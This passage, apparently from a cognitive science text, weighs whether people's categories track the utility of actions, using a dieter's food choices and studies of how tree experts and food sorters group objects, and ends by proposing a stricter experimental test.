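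These results support a link between some categories and goals, but they don't necessarily support the utility span. Suppose that for a dieter, eating celery is worth 1, low-fat yogurt 0.7 and bread 0.6, and that skipping any of these foods is worth 0.65. The yogurt is closer in utility to the bread than to the celery. But the dieter should eat the celery and the yogurt and skip the bread, so the yogurt belongs with the celery in a category of diet foods. The later measures that compare actions within each state also group the yogurt with the celery, because eating is the best action for both.

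Experts offer a better test because people with different jobs use the same objects for different purposes. In 1997 Douglas Medin and colleagues asked taxonomists, park maintenance workers and landscapers to sort kinds of trees. The taxonomists and maintenance workers grouped them largely by physical features, though they weighted the features differently. The landscapers grouped them by their uses in landscaping, as a utility-based account would predict. But the landscapers didn't rely on those groups when reasoning about which trees would share a new property.

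In 1999, Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy found a similar division with foods. People sorted the foods mainly by kind, such as meats and vegetables, and to a lesser extent by occasion, such as breakfast foods and snacks. They used kinds to guess what a food contains and occasions to guess when someone would eat it.

One could defend the utility account by counting every such guess as a decision with its own utilities. Grouping trees by biology helps with predicting disease, and grouping them by use helps with planting a street. A category like "oak" might then survive because it works fairly well for many purposes, including some that nobody has thought of yet. But a researcher can find some purpose for almost any category, so this defense again lets the researcher choose the utilities freely. In a stricter test, researchers would ask people beforehand what they might do with each object and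 how good each result would be, calculate groups from the answers, and compare those groups with the ones people form.
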